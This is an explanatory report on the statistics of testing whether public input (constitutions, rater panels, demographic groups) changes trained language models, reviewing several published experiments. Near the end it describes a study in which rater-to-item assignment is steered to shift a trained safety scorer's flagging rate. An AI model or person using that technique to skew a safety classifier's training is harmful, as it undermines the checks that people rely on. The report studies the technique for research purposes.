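Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019) compared several tests on simulated and real run scores in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. They warn against permutation tests with fewer than 10 runs per arm, and against the bootstrap, which resamples the observed scores, with fewer than 50. Their permutation test drew its labellings at random. A permutation test that uses every possible labelling keeps its false-positive rate at or below 5% if the input makes no difference to the scores, so it is safe with eight runs. Welch's test is a reasonable default.

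### When runs come in pairs

If each new run shares its seeds with an old run, or starts from the same saved model, the two scores may rise and fall together. The developer should then analyse the difference within each pair. If the scores above are in seed order, the eight differences are 6, −1, 12, 0, 10, 6, 4 and 3. Their average is still 5 and their standard deviation is 4.50, so

$$t = \frac{5}{4.50/\sqrt{8}} = 3.14$$

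with 7 degrees of freedom. The 95% interval is 1.2 to 8.8 and the p-value is about 0.016. The interval is wider than before because the paired scores have a slightly negative correlation, −0.15, and because eight differences leave fewer degrees of freedom than 16 scores.

How the developer trained the models should determine whether the test is paired, even when the unpaired test gives a smaller p-value. The unpaired test ignores any correlation between same-seed runs, which only loses precision if the correlation is positive but makes the interval too narrow if it is negative. Knopov and Shvai found same-seed correlations between −0.51 and 0.80 in the comparisons they checked both ways. In one with a correlation of −0.23, the unpaired p-value was 0.010 and the paired p-value was 0.024.

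A permutation test for paired data swaps labels only within each pair, as *How do my distributions differ?* explains. Eight pairs allow $2^8 = 256$ labellings, and 8 of them give a difference of 5 points or more in either direction, so the p-value is 0.031. With five pairs, the p-value could not be lower than 0.0625, so this test needs at least six pairs.

### Panels, runs and questions in one model

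The t-test on run scores is enough for a claim about one panel's input set and these 400 questions. For wider claims, the developer can use a mixed-effects model, which estimates several sources of variation at once. Let $y_{prq}$ be the share of two-sided answers that run $r$, trained on input from panel $p$, gives to question $q$:

$$y_{prq} = \mu + \Delta x_p + b_p + c_{pr} + u_q + v_q x_p + e_{prq}$$

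- $\mu$ is the average score under the old input set.
- $\Delta$ is the effect of the public's input, and $x_p$ is 1 for a panel and 0 for the developer's own list.
- $b_p$ is the panel's deviation from a typical panel. It is zero for the developer's list, which is fixed.
- $c_{pr}$ is the run's deviation from other runs on the same input.
- $u_q$ allows some questions to get two-sided answers more often than others.
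- $v_q$ allows the input to have more effect on some questions than on others.
- $e_{prq}$ is everything else, including answer-sampling noise.

The software estimates $\mu$ and $\Delta$ as single numbers. It treats the other terms as random draws with an average of zero and estimates how widely each one varies.

The claim determines which terms matter most. Extending the result to similar questions brings in $v_q$. In the town, this term adds only about 0.4 points of uncertainty, raising the standard error from 1.49 to 1.55. Extending the result to other panels adds more uncertainty. Suppose the developer compares the eight old runs with the earlier example's four panels, whose averages were 47, 50, 44 and 45. The difference is 4.5 points, with a 95% interval from 0.5 to 8.5.

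With one panel, $b_p$ and $\Delta$ always appear together, so no software can separate them. Lazic and colleagues argue more generally that a multilevel model can't fix an experiment that repeated the wrong thing.

#### A winner that changed

Hagmann, Meier and Riezler (2023), in *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research*, show how to apply mixed-effects models to machine learning scores. They fit one model in which two systems share an average score and another in which each has its own, then test whether the second fits significantly better. They also estimate how much of the variance comes from each setting.

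Hagmann and colleagues' main example is a fine-tuning method for summarising news articles. They compared it with the standard method using Rouge-1, which measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary. The best model from the new method scored 44.72, and the best from the standard method scored 44.15. When they included all 30 combinations of the new method's published settings and five seeds, its average fell to 41.06 and the standard method scored higher. One setting, which controls how strongly training resists change, accounted for 15% of the variance.

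The reversal shows how much a verdict depends on which runs it covers.

Both results had p-values below 0.0001, but these don't establish which method is better across runs. The test included a term for each article but none for each run, so it treated scores from the same run as independent. The seed accounted for 0.7% of the variance, which Hagmann and colleagues call negligible, but that corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.1 Rouge points between seeds, nearly twice the best model's 0.57-point lead. This estimate is rough because it comes from only five seeds, but it is a good reason to include $c_{pr}$.

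#### Corrections for few runs

Standard tests of mixed-effects models assume that the variance between runs is known almost exactly. A handful of runs gives only a rough estimate of it, so the tests produce false positives more often than they should. Medical trials that assign whole groups of patients to a treatment have the same problem, with groups in place of runs and patients in place of answers.

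*Increased risk of type I errors in cluster randomised trials* (Kahan, Forbes and colleagues, 2016) reanalysed a trial that compared two blood-transfusion policies. The trial had 936 patients in six groups, three for each policy.

| Analysis | p-value |
|---|---|
| Ignoring the groups | below 0.001 |
| Mixed-effects model, uncorrected | 0.01 |
| Mixed-effects model, corrected | 0.04 |
| Comparing the six group averages | 0.12 |

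The estimated effect was the same every time. In simulations with six groups and no real effect, uncorrected mixed-effects models gave false positives about 8.5% of the time. The false positive rate was close to 5% for the corrected models and the comparison of group averages.

Nugent and Kleinman found that likelihood-ratio tests, the kind Hagmann and colleagues use, produce the most false positives when there are few groups with many observations each, as in the town's experiment. The usual remedy is a t distribution with suitable degrees of freedom, such as the number of groups minus two or a Satterthwaite estimate from the data. Software doesn't always default to a safe option. For balanced designs, a plain t-test on the group averages also kept the false positive rate close to 5%, so the town can analyse its 16 run scores directly with little loss.

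*Inference for the treatment effect in staircase designs with continuous outcomes* reports that, with four groups in total, corrections improved the confidence intervals but did not bring their coverage up to 95%. A developer with two panels per arm would face a similar shortfall in coverage.

### Runs that collapse

Suppose the last new run had collapsed and scored 12% instead of 44%. The new arm's average would fall to 43%, and the difference would be 1 point with an interval from about −10 to 12. Without that run, the difference would be 5.4 points with an interval from 2.1 to 8.8. The result would depend on whether the developer kept or dropped that run, so the developer needs to write a rule for excluding runs in advance.

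A good rule for excluding runs is based on signs of technical failure, such as a crashed machine, an infinite training loss or a model that returns empty answers, and not on the behaviour under test. Someone who doesn't know which arm a run belongs to should apply it. The developer then reports the number of runs excluded from each arm and the result with and without them.

Sometimes a low score is a legitimate result. The low-scoring seed in the Greek study did not meet any technical definition of failure, so Kirouane and Petrocheilos kept it in their comparison of 15 models. The seed belonged to the group that scored higher overall, so keeping it weakened the evidence for their finding.

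The changed input may also cause runs to collapse. If three of the eight new runs fail and none of the eight old ones do, excluding all three could hide the most important consequence of the change. The evidence would still be weak, because Fisher's exact test, which compares two such counts, gives a p-value of 0.2. With no failures among the old runs, five of the new ones would have to fail for the p-value to drop below 0.05.

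When some runs collapse, it is safer to report the failure rate separately and state which runs each average includes than to rely on a test based on medians or ranks to limit their influence. Colas and colleagues found that the Mann-Whitney rank test gave more than 10% false positives when scores fell into two clusters and one arm varied twice as much as the other.

### Several metrics

The developer named one target metric in advance, so its p-value needs no correction. If the developer had named ten unrelated targets and the panel's principle affected none of them, the chance of at least one false positive would be $1-0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. Colas and colleagues therefore recommend correcting for the number of comparisons.

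Bonferroni's method, the simplest, divides the 5% threshold by the number of metrics. Holm's method gives the same protection and misses fewer real effects. With three metrics, it compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/3, the next with 0.05/2 and the largest with 0.05, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. For p-values of 0.007, 0.02 and 0.04, only the first is significant under Bonferroni's method, while all three are significant under Holm's.

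Both methods can be too strict when metrics overlap, as "gives both sides" and "number of arguments for the less favoured side" do. A permutation test can allow for the overlap. *Power and Stability Properties of Resampling-Based Multiple Testing Procedures* describes Westfall and Young's method for doing this. The developer relabels whole runs, keeping each model's scores together, then calculates a t value for every metric and records only the largest absolute value. The developer repeats this for every labelling. A metric's corrected p-value is the share of labellings whose recorded value is at least as large as the metric's absolute t value under the real labels. *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement* applies the same idea to brain scans, keeping each image whole while testing many points within it.

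Having few runs leaves little room to correct for multiple comparisons. With four runs per arm, the smallest possible permutation p-value is 0.029, which is above the Bonferroni threshold of 0.025 for two metrics.

### Showing that the effect is negligible

To claim that the panel's input made no important difference, the developer uses the earlier equivalence test with the same margin of ±3 points. Both of its one-sided tests succeed at the 5% level exactly when the 90% interval lies inside that margin.

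Suppose 20 runs per arm give a difference of 0.6 points with a standard error of 1.0. The 90% interval is −1.1 to 2.3, so the developer can call the effect negligible by its own definition. With eight runs per arm and a standard error of 1.5, the same difference would have an interval from −2.0 to 3.2, and the developer could not conclude either that the effect is negligible or that it isn't.

Knopov and Shvai examined a study that compared two ways of training an image model, with two runs each. The methods' scores differed by less than 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1, which was within the 0.01 margin for equivalence, but the 90% interval for the difference ran from −0.032 to 0.043, too wide to establish equivalence. With noise of that size, two runs per method would establish equivalence only about 3% of the time, even if the methods were identical.

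An effect can also be real but negligible. In another of their comparisons, two learning rates gave accuracies 0.40 points apart over 25 pairs of models, with a 90% interval from 0.28 to 0.52. The interval excludes zero but lies well inside a margin of 1 point.

If the developer claims that the new principle did not affect answers about settled questions or library hours, each control metric also has to pass its own equivalence test. The developer doesn't need to correct for multiple metrics, because the claim fails if any one control fails its test.

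Occasional collapses make equivalence tests unreliable. If one run in ten collapses under the new input, there is a 43% chance that none of eight runs will collapse. The arms could then look equivalent even though the new input sometimes ruins the model.

### Reading the result

A significant difference from the old arm could still come from length or wording, so the developer also compares the new arm directly with a placebo arm. In these invented results, the margin is ±3 points and brackets show 95% intervals. The third row has 20 runs per arm and the others have eight.

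| Verdict | New minus old | New minus placebo | What the developer can say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear effect | +5.0 (1.8 to 8.2) | +4.5 (1.3 to 7.7) | The content of this input set raised the score under this recipe. The size of the rise is uncertain. |
| Effect no larger than placebo | +5.0 (1.8 to 8.2) | +0.5 (−2.7 to 3.7) | Changing the input set raised the score, but an irrelevant change raised it about as much. The result gives no good reason to credit what the panel asked for. |
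| Shown to be negligible | +0.6 (−1.4 to 2.6) | +0.4 (−1.6 to 2.4) | Any effect on this metric is probably smaller than 3 points, because the 90% interval for new minus old (−1.1 to 2.3) lies inside the margin. |
| Inconclusive | +2.5 (−0.7 to 5.7) | +2.0 (−1.2 to 5.2) | The data fit both no effect and one large enough to matter to the panel. Only more runs or a less noisy metric can settle it. |

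## What published public-input experiments show

The town based its verdict on 16 models and a placebo arm. Researchers working with real public input have trained fewer language models on each input set, usually without a placebo arm. The same questions still apply to their experiments: what changed between the arms, what stayed the same, how many runs and panels there were, what the error bars cover, and which claim the results support.

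This report has already drawn examples from two of the three experiments below, those by Huang and colleagues and by Sana and colleagues. The other is from *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* by Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), who collected 27,375 ratings of model answers from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, then trained models on the ratings of one social group at a time.

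| | Huang and colleagues | Sana and colleagues | Ali and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changed | The constitution | Whose preferences count, and how much | Which group's ratings the model learned from |
| What they matched | Data, prompts, settings, steps, seeds, number of ideas | Starting model, settings, steps and later the size of the weight change | Number of ratings |
| Runs per input set | One | One at each of three model sizes | One on each of seven starting models |
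| Samples of the public | One | One panel | One sample per group |
| What the error bars cover | Raters' choices between answers | Test questions and the judge's rankings | Test answers and differences between the seven models |
| Best-supported claim | These two models differ | Training on one small set of raters gives answers the judge prefers | These particular ratings shift behaviour in several models |

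### One model for each constitution

The great strength of Collective Constitutional AI is how closely it matched the two models it compared. Huang and colleagues gave both the same pretraining data, human feedback on helpfulness, harmful test prompts to practise on, settings, number of training steps and seeds. They also matched the number of ideas in the two constitutions. The standard constitution, which Anthropic had published for its Claude models, had 95 distinct ideas by their count, so they added public statements in order of support across opinion groups until the public constitution had 95 too. They did this because they thought training was more likely to work if the two documents were alike, but it also makes it hard to attribute a difference in scores to one constitution having more ideas.

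About half of the concepts appear in both constitutions. The public's list puts more weight on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility, and it more often describes behaviour to aim for than behaviour to avoid. Because the experiment swapped the whole list at once, it can't show which of these differences mattered. Training both models on the same harmful prompts may also have weakened the effect of the public's input. Huang and colleagues think that prompts suited to the public's principles might have worked better.

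They tested the two models alongside Claude Instant 1.2, a model that Anthropic had already released.

| Measure | Public | Standard | Claude Instant 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge, % correct) | 72.3 | 72.4 | 73.2 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics, % correct) | 85.6 | 85.2 | 86.4 |
| Helpfulness (Elo) | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 | 0 |
| Harmlessness (Elo) | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 | 0 |

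An Elo score turns people's choices between two models' answers into a number. A lead of 22 points corresponds to winning

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-22/400}} \approx 0.53$$

of the comparisons, or 53%. Raters made 500 comparisons for each pair of models. If these were independent, the gap between two models would have a standard error of about 13 points, which puts the 22-point gap at 1.7 standard errors. Huang and colleagues call it only just statistically significant, and even that may be generous. Whichever it is, one model per constitution gives no information about training luck, so the ± figures can't include it.

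The last column suggests how much difference that luck might make. Claude Instant had the same size and architecture as the other two models, and Anthropic used the standard constitution for its Claude models. Yet Claude Instant trails the standard model by 22 points on harmlessness, the same gap as the public model. Huang and colleagues warn that Claude Instant also has features added for the product, so it is not a repeated run of the standard model. Still, the comparison shows that a gap this large can appear without a change of constitution.

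#### Nine categories, two models

In the best-known result, the public model had a lower bias score than the standard one for all nine kinds of social bias covered by the BBQ test, including those about age, disability and religion. BBQ asks questions with too little information to answer, such as which of two people did something wrong, and checks whether a model falls back on stereotypes.

The nine category scores are not independent, because they all come from the same two models. A model that is slightly more likely to answer "there isn't enough information" will look less biased about age, disability and religion alike, whether that tendency came from the constitution or from the random seed. If the constitution had no effect and the categories were independent, the public model would score better in all nine by chance once in 512 tries. If chance differences between the models instead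 had a correlation of 0.5 from one category to another, this would happen one time in ten. Treating the categories as replications would therefore be pseudoreplication, just as it would be for repeated answers.

Another result makes a shared cause more plausible. On a test built from opinion surveys, the public model's answers were 2 to 3 points less representative of Americans across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the model declining to give opinions more often. A general tendency to hold back could lower both scores. That tendency would also fit the public's principles about impartiality, so the constitution remains a good candidate. However, the nine categories add little evidence that it is the cause.

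The public model also beat Claude Instant in only six of the nine categories. The product features again confound this comparison, but a baseline of training runs that differed only in seed might have shown similar reversals.

Huang and colleagues also give examples of the two models' answers. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the scientific consensus at length, while the standard model declined to answer. The researchers had read both constitutions and chose such prompts to bring out differences, so the examples show what a difference could look like, but not how common it is.

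Together these results support the claim that the two models differ, in ways that mostly fit their constitutions. To claim that the public constitution lowers bias under this recipe, the team would need to train more models on each constitution. The most useful first step would be to train three more standard models with new seeds, which would show how much the bias scores vary when only the seed changes. Three more public models would then bring the total to four per constitution. If every public model were less biased than every standard one, a permutation test would give a p-value of 0.029.

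Researchers could first test how much the constitution depends on which members of the public were sampled, without training a model. Huang and colleagues have released the votes, so anyone could split the 1,002 participants randomly into two halves, select the statements with the most support in each half, and count how many appear on both lists. If the lists are nearly the same, another sample would probably have chosen a similar constitution from these statements. This test doesn't account for statements that other participants might have proposed.

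### A small gap and a large one

Sana and colleagues' Hard Panel model was trained on their panel of 145 raters, their US-Rep model on the representative subset of 230 raters, and their Full model on the whole pool, a public dataset named PRISM. The Soft Panel model was also trained on the whole pool, but each rater's preferences were weighted in proportion to that person's chance of selection in the lottery. The fifth version was the starting model without any of this training.

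For the test, they took the 75 principles from Huang and colleagues' public constitution and had GPT-5.2 write 40 questions about each. GPT-5.2 then ranked the five versions' answers to all 3,000 questions, five times over. This is a sensible target, because a different group of Americans had written the principles. For the largest models, with 8 billion parameters, the results were:

| Comparison | Win rate | 95% interval | Training noise that would undo it (points) |
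|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Panel against Full | 52.0% | 50.6% to 53.4% | 0.7 |
| Hard Panel against US-Rep | 57.6% | 56.1% to 59.2% | 3.8 |
| Hard Panel against Full | 61.8% | 60.2% to 63.4% | 6.0 |

The intervals come from resampling the judge's results, which Sana and colleagues describe in one place as resampling questions and in another as resampling rankings. Their width is consistent with resampling questions, since 15,000 independent rankings would have given the Soft Panel an interval of about 51.2% to 52.8%. Neither method accounts for variation between training runs or in the selection of the panel, because every answer came from the same trained models.

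The last column, calculated from these figures, shows how large the standard deviation in the win rate from retraining both models on the same data would have to be for the result to stop being significant at the 5% level. For the Soft Panel, this threshold is only 0.7 points. Sana and colleagues report no repeated training runs with different seeds, so the true standard deviation is unknown and could easily be larger. The Hard Panel's lead over the Full version would remain significant with far more noise.

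#### What three model sizes add

They also trained every version on models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, and the five versions ranked in the same order at every size. This is better evidence than asking the 8-billion models more questions would have been, because each size required new training runs. For each version, the table shows the average number of other versions it beat, out of four, minus the Full version's average.

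| Difference from Full | 1B | 3B | 8B | 8B, matched weight change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Panel | 0.038 | 0.045 | 0.076 | 0.066 |
| Hard Panel | 0.486 | 0.556 | 0.529 | 0.497 |

If the Soft Panel's weights made no difference, all three gaps would still have the same sign one time in four. The sizes of the gaps are more informative. A t-test that treats the three models as repeated runs gives an average gap of 0.053 for the Soft Panel, with a 95% interval from 0.003 to 0.103. For the Hard Panel, the average is 0.524, with an interval from 0.44 to 0.61. With only three values each, these intervals depend heavily on assuming that the gaps follow a bell curve, and models of different sizes are not true repeats. Even so, training luck is very unlikely to explain the Hard Panel's lead, while the Soft Panel's lead is only suggestive evidence of a real effect.

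The table only partly supports the study's conclusion that the panels' advantage grows with model size. The Soft Panel's lead grows, but the Hard Panel's lead over the Full version is slightly smaller at 8 billion parameters than at 3 billion.

The last column comes from the earlier check on the size of the weight changes, which left the order unchanged. Sana and colleagues mention that the gap between the Soft Panel and Full versions also shrank, from 0.076 to 0.066, although they had retrained only the Hard Panel and US-Rep versions. On another scale they report, the same gap fell from 0.087 to 0.054. These changes must come from a new round of judging, or from ranking the same answers against different rivals, so they show how much a gap this small can move without any training.

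#### Is the large gap about representation?

The Hard Panel's lead has a different weakness. The versions' ranking follows the size of their training sets exactly.

| Version | Preference pairs | Average passes through the pairs | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Panel | 5,737 | 20 | 1 |
| US-Rep | 9,541 | 12 | 2 |
| Soft Panel | 57,750 | 2 | 3 |
| Full | 57,750 | 2 | 4 |

Perhaps repeating a small set of preferences many times teaches a model a more consistent style, which the judge prefers regardless of who the raters are. Matching the weight change doesn't rule this out, because the retrained Hard Panel version still saw each pair about 12 times.

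A result in the study itself makes it harder to credit representation. Let $L_i$ be the average training loss on rater $i$'s preferences, $\pi_i$ that rater's chance of selection, and $k = 145$ the size of the panel. The Soft Panel version minimises

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i}\pi_i L_i$$

Sana and colleagues prove that the Soft Panel's objective equals the Hard Panel's objective averaged over every panel the lottery could draw, so the Soft Panel has the same demographic balance on average. If that balance explained the Hard Panel's lead over the Full version, one would expect the Soft Panel to share much of that lead, but its own is only about a seventh as large. This suggests that most of the Hard Panel's lead came from the small training set or from the particular people on that panel. It isn't proof, because averaging objectives isn't the same as averaging trained models. Sana and colleagues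 instead suggest that their lottery covers rare groups better than the US-Rep subset does, and leave the question to future work.

The Soft Panel's small lead could also come from weighting raters equally, rather than from its selection weights. Before applying those weights, its training counts every rater equally, however many answers that person rated. The Full version instead counts every pair equally, so people who supplied more pairs have more influence.

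Answer length could also affect win rates. *PRISM-X* (2026) describes an experiment in which preference training made models' first replies 71 characters longer on average, and longer replies won more approval. In Sana and colleagues' tests, the longer of two answers won 53.7% of the time. For length alone to produce a 52% win rate, the Soft Panel's answers would have to be longer than the Full version's on about 77% of the questions. That is possible, but reporting each version's average length would easily show whether it happened. Length alone can't explain the 61.8% win rate, because even a version whose answers were always longer would be expected to win only about 53.7% of the time.

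The panel's quotas matched the US population on seven characteristics, such as age, religion and education, but only 56 of the 145 raters were in the United States. Another 27 were in the United Kingdom. The panel's views may therefore differ from those of Americans with the same characteristics.

The two missing placebos described earlier would take little work to run, because the ratings already exist and the 1-billion-parameter model is small. Five more lottery panels and five random groups of 145 raters would need ten training runs, each with a new seed, and no new participants. If all five panels beat all five random groups, the permutation p-value would be 0.008, and the size of the training set couldn't explain the difference. If they scored about the same, the small training set would be the more likely cause. Two panels from this pool would share at least 15 members on average, so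 it would be safer to apply the result to PRISM's raters than to the wider public.

For the Soft Panel, shuffling the selection weights among raters would keep the equal voices and remove only the demographic information.

### Seven models, one sample of each group

Ali and colleagues asked each participant to rate five answers to questions about gender, on a five-point scale, for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. They used LoRA and direct preference optimisation to train seven open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on each group's ratings. GPT-4o-mini then scored each trained model's answers, rating toxicity from 0 to 1 and emotional awareness as either 0 or 1.

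| Comparison | Behaviour | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal minus conservative raters | Emotional awareness | 0.049 | 0.010 |
| White minus Black raters | Emotional awareness | 0.046 | 0.001 |
| Female minus male raters | Toxicity | −0.035 | 0.002 |

These are differences of 3.5 to 4.9 points on a scale of 100, about the size that the town's panel cared about.

#### How different models can stand in for repeated runs

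The seven models matter because of how the analysis combines them. For each group, let $\theta_i$ be the change in model $i$'s score after training. The average gives each model a weight of

$$w_i = \frac{1}{\sigma_i^2 + \tau^2}$$

where $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance within that model's results and $\tau^2$ is the estimated variance between models. Each model had only one run for each group. If training luck is large, the seven changes will be widely scattered, $\tau^2$ will rise, and the interval will widen. The analysis can't tell luck from real differences between models, but for an average effect it doesn't have to. A single model trained seven times would have given a cleaner estimate of luck and no evidence that the effect extends to other models.

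For the difference between groups $j$ and $k$, the supplement to the paper gives

$$\text{variance} = \frac{1}{\sum_i w_i^{(j)}} + \frac{1}{\sum_i w_i^{(k)}}$$

The formula for the published intervals adds the two groups' variances as though their results were independent, but both groups used the same seven starting models. A model that responds strongly to any fine-tuning will raise both groups' averages. Most of that increase cancels when one average is subtracted from the other, but the formula counts it in both variances, so the published intervals are probably too wide. They are too narrow if models with higher results in one group tend to have lower results in the other.

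The p-values may instead be too low. The usual version of this method uses a normal distribution, which ignores the uncertainty in estimating $\tau^2$ from only seven models. If Ali and colleagues used it, switching to a t distribution with 6 degrees of freedom would raise the three p-values to about 0.04, 0.02 and 0.02, all still below 0.05.

A t-test on seven differences, one per model, is simpler and avoids both problems. Each difference is the model's score after training on one group's ratings minus its score after training on the other's. Ali and colleagues have published the results for each model, so this analysis would require no new training.

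#### What the seven models share

All seven models in a group learned from the same people. If the Black participants in this sample happened to be unusually generous raters, all seven scores would shift together. $\tau^2$ would stay the same, and the interval would not show that the sample was unusual.

The p-value of 0.001 implies a standard error of about 0.014 for the difference between White and Black raters. If a new sample of raters typically moved each group's result by as little as 0.013, the total uncertainty would make the difference non-significant. The study gives no estimate of how much results vary between samples of raters.

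The samples were also small. The 138 Black participants supplied at most 690 ratings of each quality, spread over about 1,760 answers. If the answers went to raters at random, only about a third of those rated by one group were also rated by an equally large sample from the other. So the two groups' models learned partly from different answers, which adds sampling noise. The groups may also have differed in other ways, such as where they lived. Nearly half of all participants lived in Germany, and an equal number of ratings doesn't guarantee an equal mix of countries.

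A second sample of White raters would test this. The study had 748 White participants, enough for five separate groups of 138. Training the seven models on another group would take seven short LoRA runs. If two groups of White raters produced models that differed by 0.04, the original gap of 0.046 would be unremarkable. If they differed by 0.005, ethnicity or something associated with it would be a much better explanation for the gap. One extra group gives only one comparison, but the remaining White participants could supply more. Another sample of Black raters would require recruiting more people.

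#### Effects on other behaviours

Ali and colleagues also tested whether each difference carried over to the behaviour that the ratings hadn't covered. They found no significant carry-over (p = 0.86, 0.50 and 0.88) and concluded that the effects are specific to one behaviour. High p-values don't establish that, for the reasons given earlier about equivalence tests. The study's own results also suggest that the two behaviours are linked, because training on toxicity ratings raised emotional awareness by 0.068, nearly as much as the 0.083 from training on emotional awareness ratings.

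General knowledge scores also varied, though none of the training was about general knowledge. The 17 versions of one model, Qwen3-14B, scored between 51.4% and 61.4% on the same 1,000 MMLU questions. Those versions had different training data, so this range doesn't show how much scores vary with the random seed alone. But such large differences in an unrelated score are a reason for caution about results from a single run per condition.

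The judge, GPT-4o-mini, is another weak point. Two people checked its scores on 50 answers and agreed with it 85% of the time. That is enough to rule out a useless judge, but the judge could still be a few points more lenient towards one group's models. Having people mark more answers from each arm would help more than new training runs.

How a developer uses people's ratings may matter more than who gives them. In the same study, when raters disagreed, training on every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242, while training on the majority's verdict reduced it by 0.158. That difference is more than twice as large as the one between female and male raters. However, keeping every rating also gives the model more data to learn from, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of how disagreement is handled.

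### Redrawing the input can reverse the result

A more recent experiment varied both the training run and the draw of the input. In *Feedback Gerrymandering*, Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026) asked whether someone could steer a model by choosing who judges which items. Each person judged honestly and judged the same number of items in every arm, and only the assignment of people to items changed.

The trained model was a safety scorer, which rates other models' answers as safe or unsafe. In the largest text experiment, 144 people each judged nine of 432 answers, with three judges per answer. In one arm, an algorithm used people's past judgements to assign each answer to those most likely to call it unsafe. In the reference arm, the assignments were random. The researchers trained the scorer three times for each arm.

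Steering appeared to lower the share of answers that the model flagged as unsafe by 5.5 points when compared with two random assignments, but to raise it by 6.1 points when compared with six others. Retraining the steered models in the new computing environment accounted for 0.1 points of this 11.7-point swing, and changing the reference assignments accounted for the remaining 11.6.

Both intervals included zero, so neither result was significant. But the two original assignments alone would have given the wrong direction for the estimate. Models trained on different random assignments disagreed on 13% of their decisions on average, even though the same 144 people had supplied all the judgements. Some of that disagreement may be training instability, which any change in the data can trigger. Disagreement was below 2% in two of the other three text experiments, so the risk varies a great deal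 between datasets.

Liu and colleagues calculated their intervals by resampling the test conversations, training runs and random assignments together. None of the three experiments above has error bars that account for all three sources of variation. But some of Liu and colleagues' text experiments had only two training runs, so the intervals for those are probably too narrow. Resampling two runs captures on average only half of the variance between runs, and resampling three captures two-thirds.

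In a separate experiment, people had rated how hazardous traffic videos looked, and steering moved the trained model's ratings up by 3.6 points or down by 3.5 on a 100-point scale. In a placebo test, the algorithm received another person's history in place of each rater's own and lost its advantage. This is strong evidence that the effect came from knowing how each rater tends to judge, not from the reassignment itself.

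The best use of extra runs would be to try more random assignments for the unsettled text result, because the reference arm caused nearly all of the swing. The scorer has only 2 billion parameters and trains with LoRA, so these runs would take little compute, but they would still cover only the same 144 people. None of the four studies trained models on input from a second, separately recruited sample of the same public.

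### When only the document changes

OpenAI's collective alignment exercise of August 2025 led to changes to the Model Spec. It is sometimes useful as evidence of public influence, but of a different kind, because it had no experimental arms to compare and no retrained model.

OpenAI compared participants' rankings of four answers with those of its Model Spec Ranker, a reasoning model that read the Spec and ranked the same answers. When the ranker was GPT-5 Thinking, people agreed with it about 80% of the time. In one version of the process, a model then proposed changes to the Spec, and OpenAI kept those that brought the ranker's rankings closer to the participants'.

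This is a kind of counterfactual test, since it changes only the text that an already trained model reads, and the rankings change as a result. It measures how that particular model interprets the text, which OpenAI lists as a limitation. The ranker had already learned from data about human preferences, and another model might interpret the same sentence differently. OpenAI also didn't ask participants whether the final changes matched what they had meant.

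OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Spec as a shared framework for training, evaluation and governance, but a change to the document is only weak evidence that the model changed. An earlier post, *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), announced a major revision and reported that OpenAI's models followed the Spec much better than its best system of the previous May. OpenAI thought that policy changes explained some of the improvement and better alignment explained most of it. That may be right, but comparing two releases can't show how much each contributed.

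Academic work on the drafting process has the same gap. *Living constitutions* tests a procedure for revising a public constitution by simulating the citizens and the committee. In the simulation, the document stayed stable when half of the citizens acted in bad faith, as long as three-quarters of the committee acted in good faith. This result is about who can capture the text, and it doesn't show how a model trained on that text would behave.

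OpenAI could close this gap without retraining its largest models. It could pick one adopted change with a clear predicted effect on behaviour, give an existing model the old and new wording as instructions, and compare the answers. If the answers don't differ, training on the new wording is less likely to change them. If they do, OpenAI could train a small model several times each on the old wording, the new wording and a paraphrase of the old wording. Outside researchers could use the participants' responses, which OpenAI has released, to train small models on the rankings from two random halves of the participants, with several seeds for each half. They could then check whether models trained on different halves differ more than models trained on the same half with different seeds.
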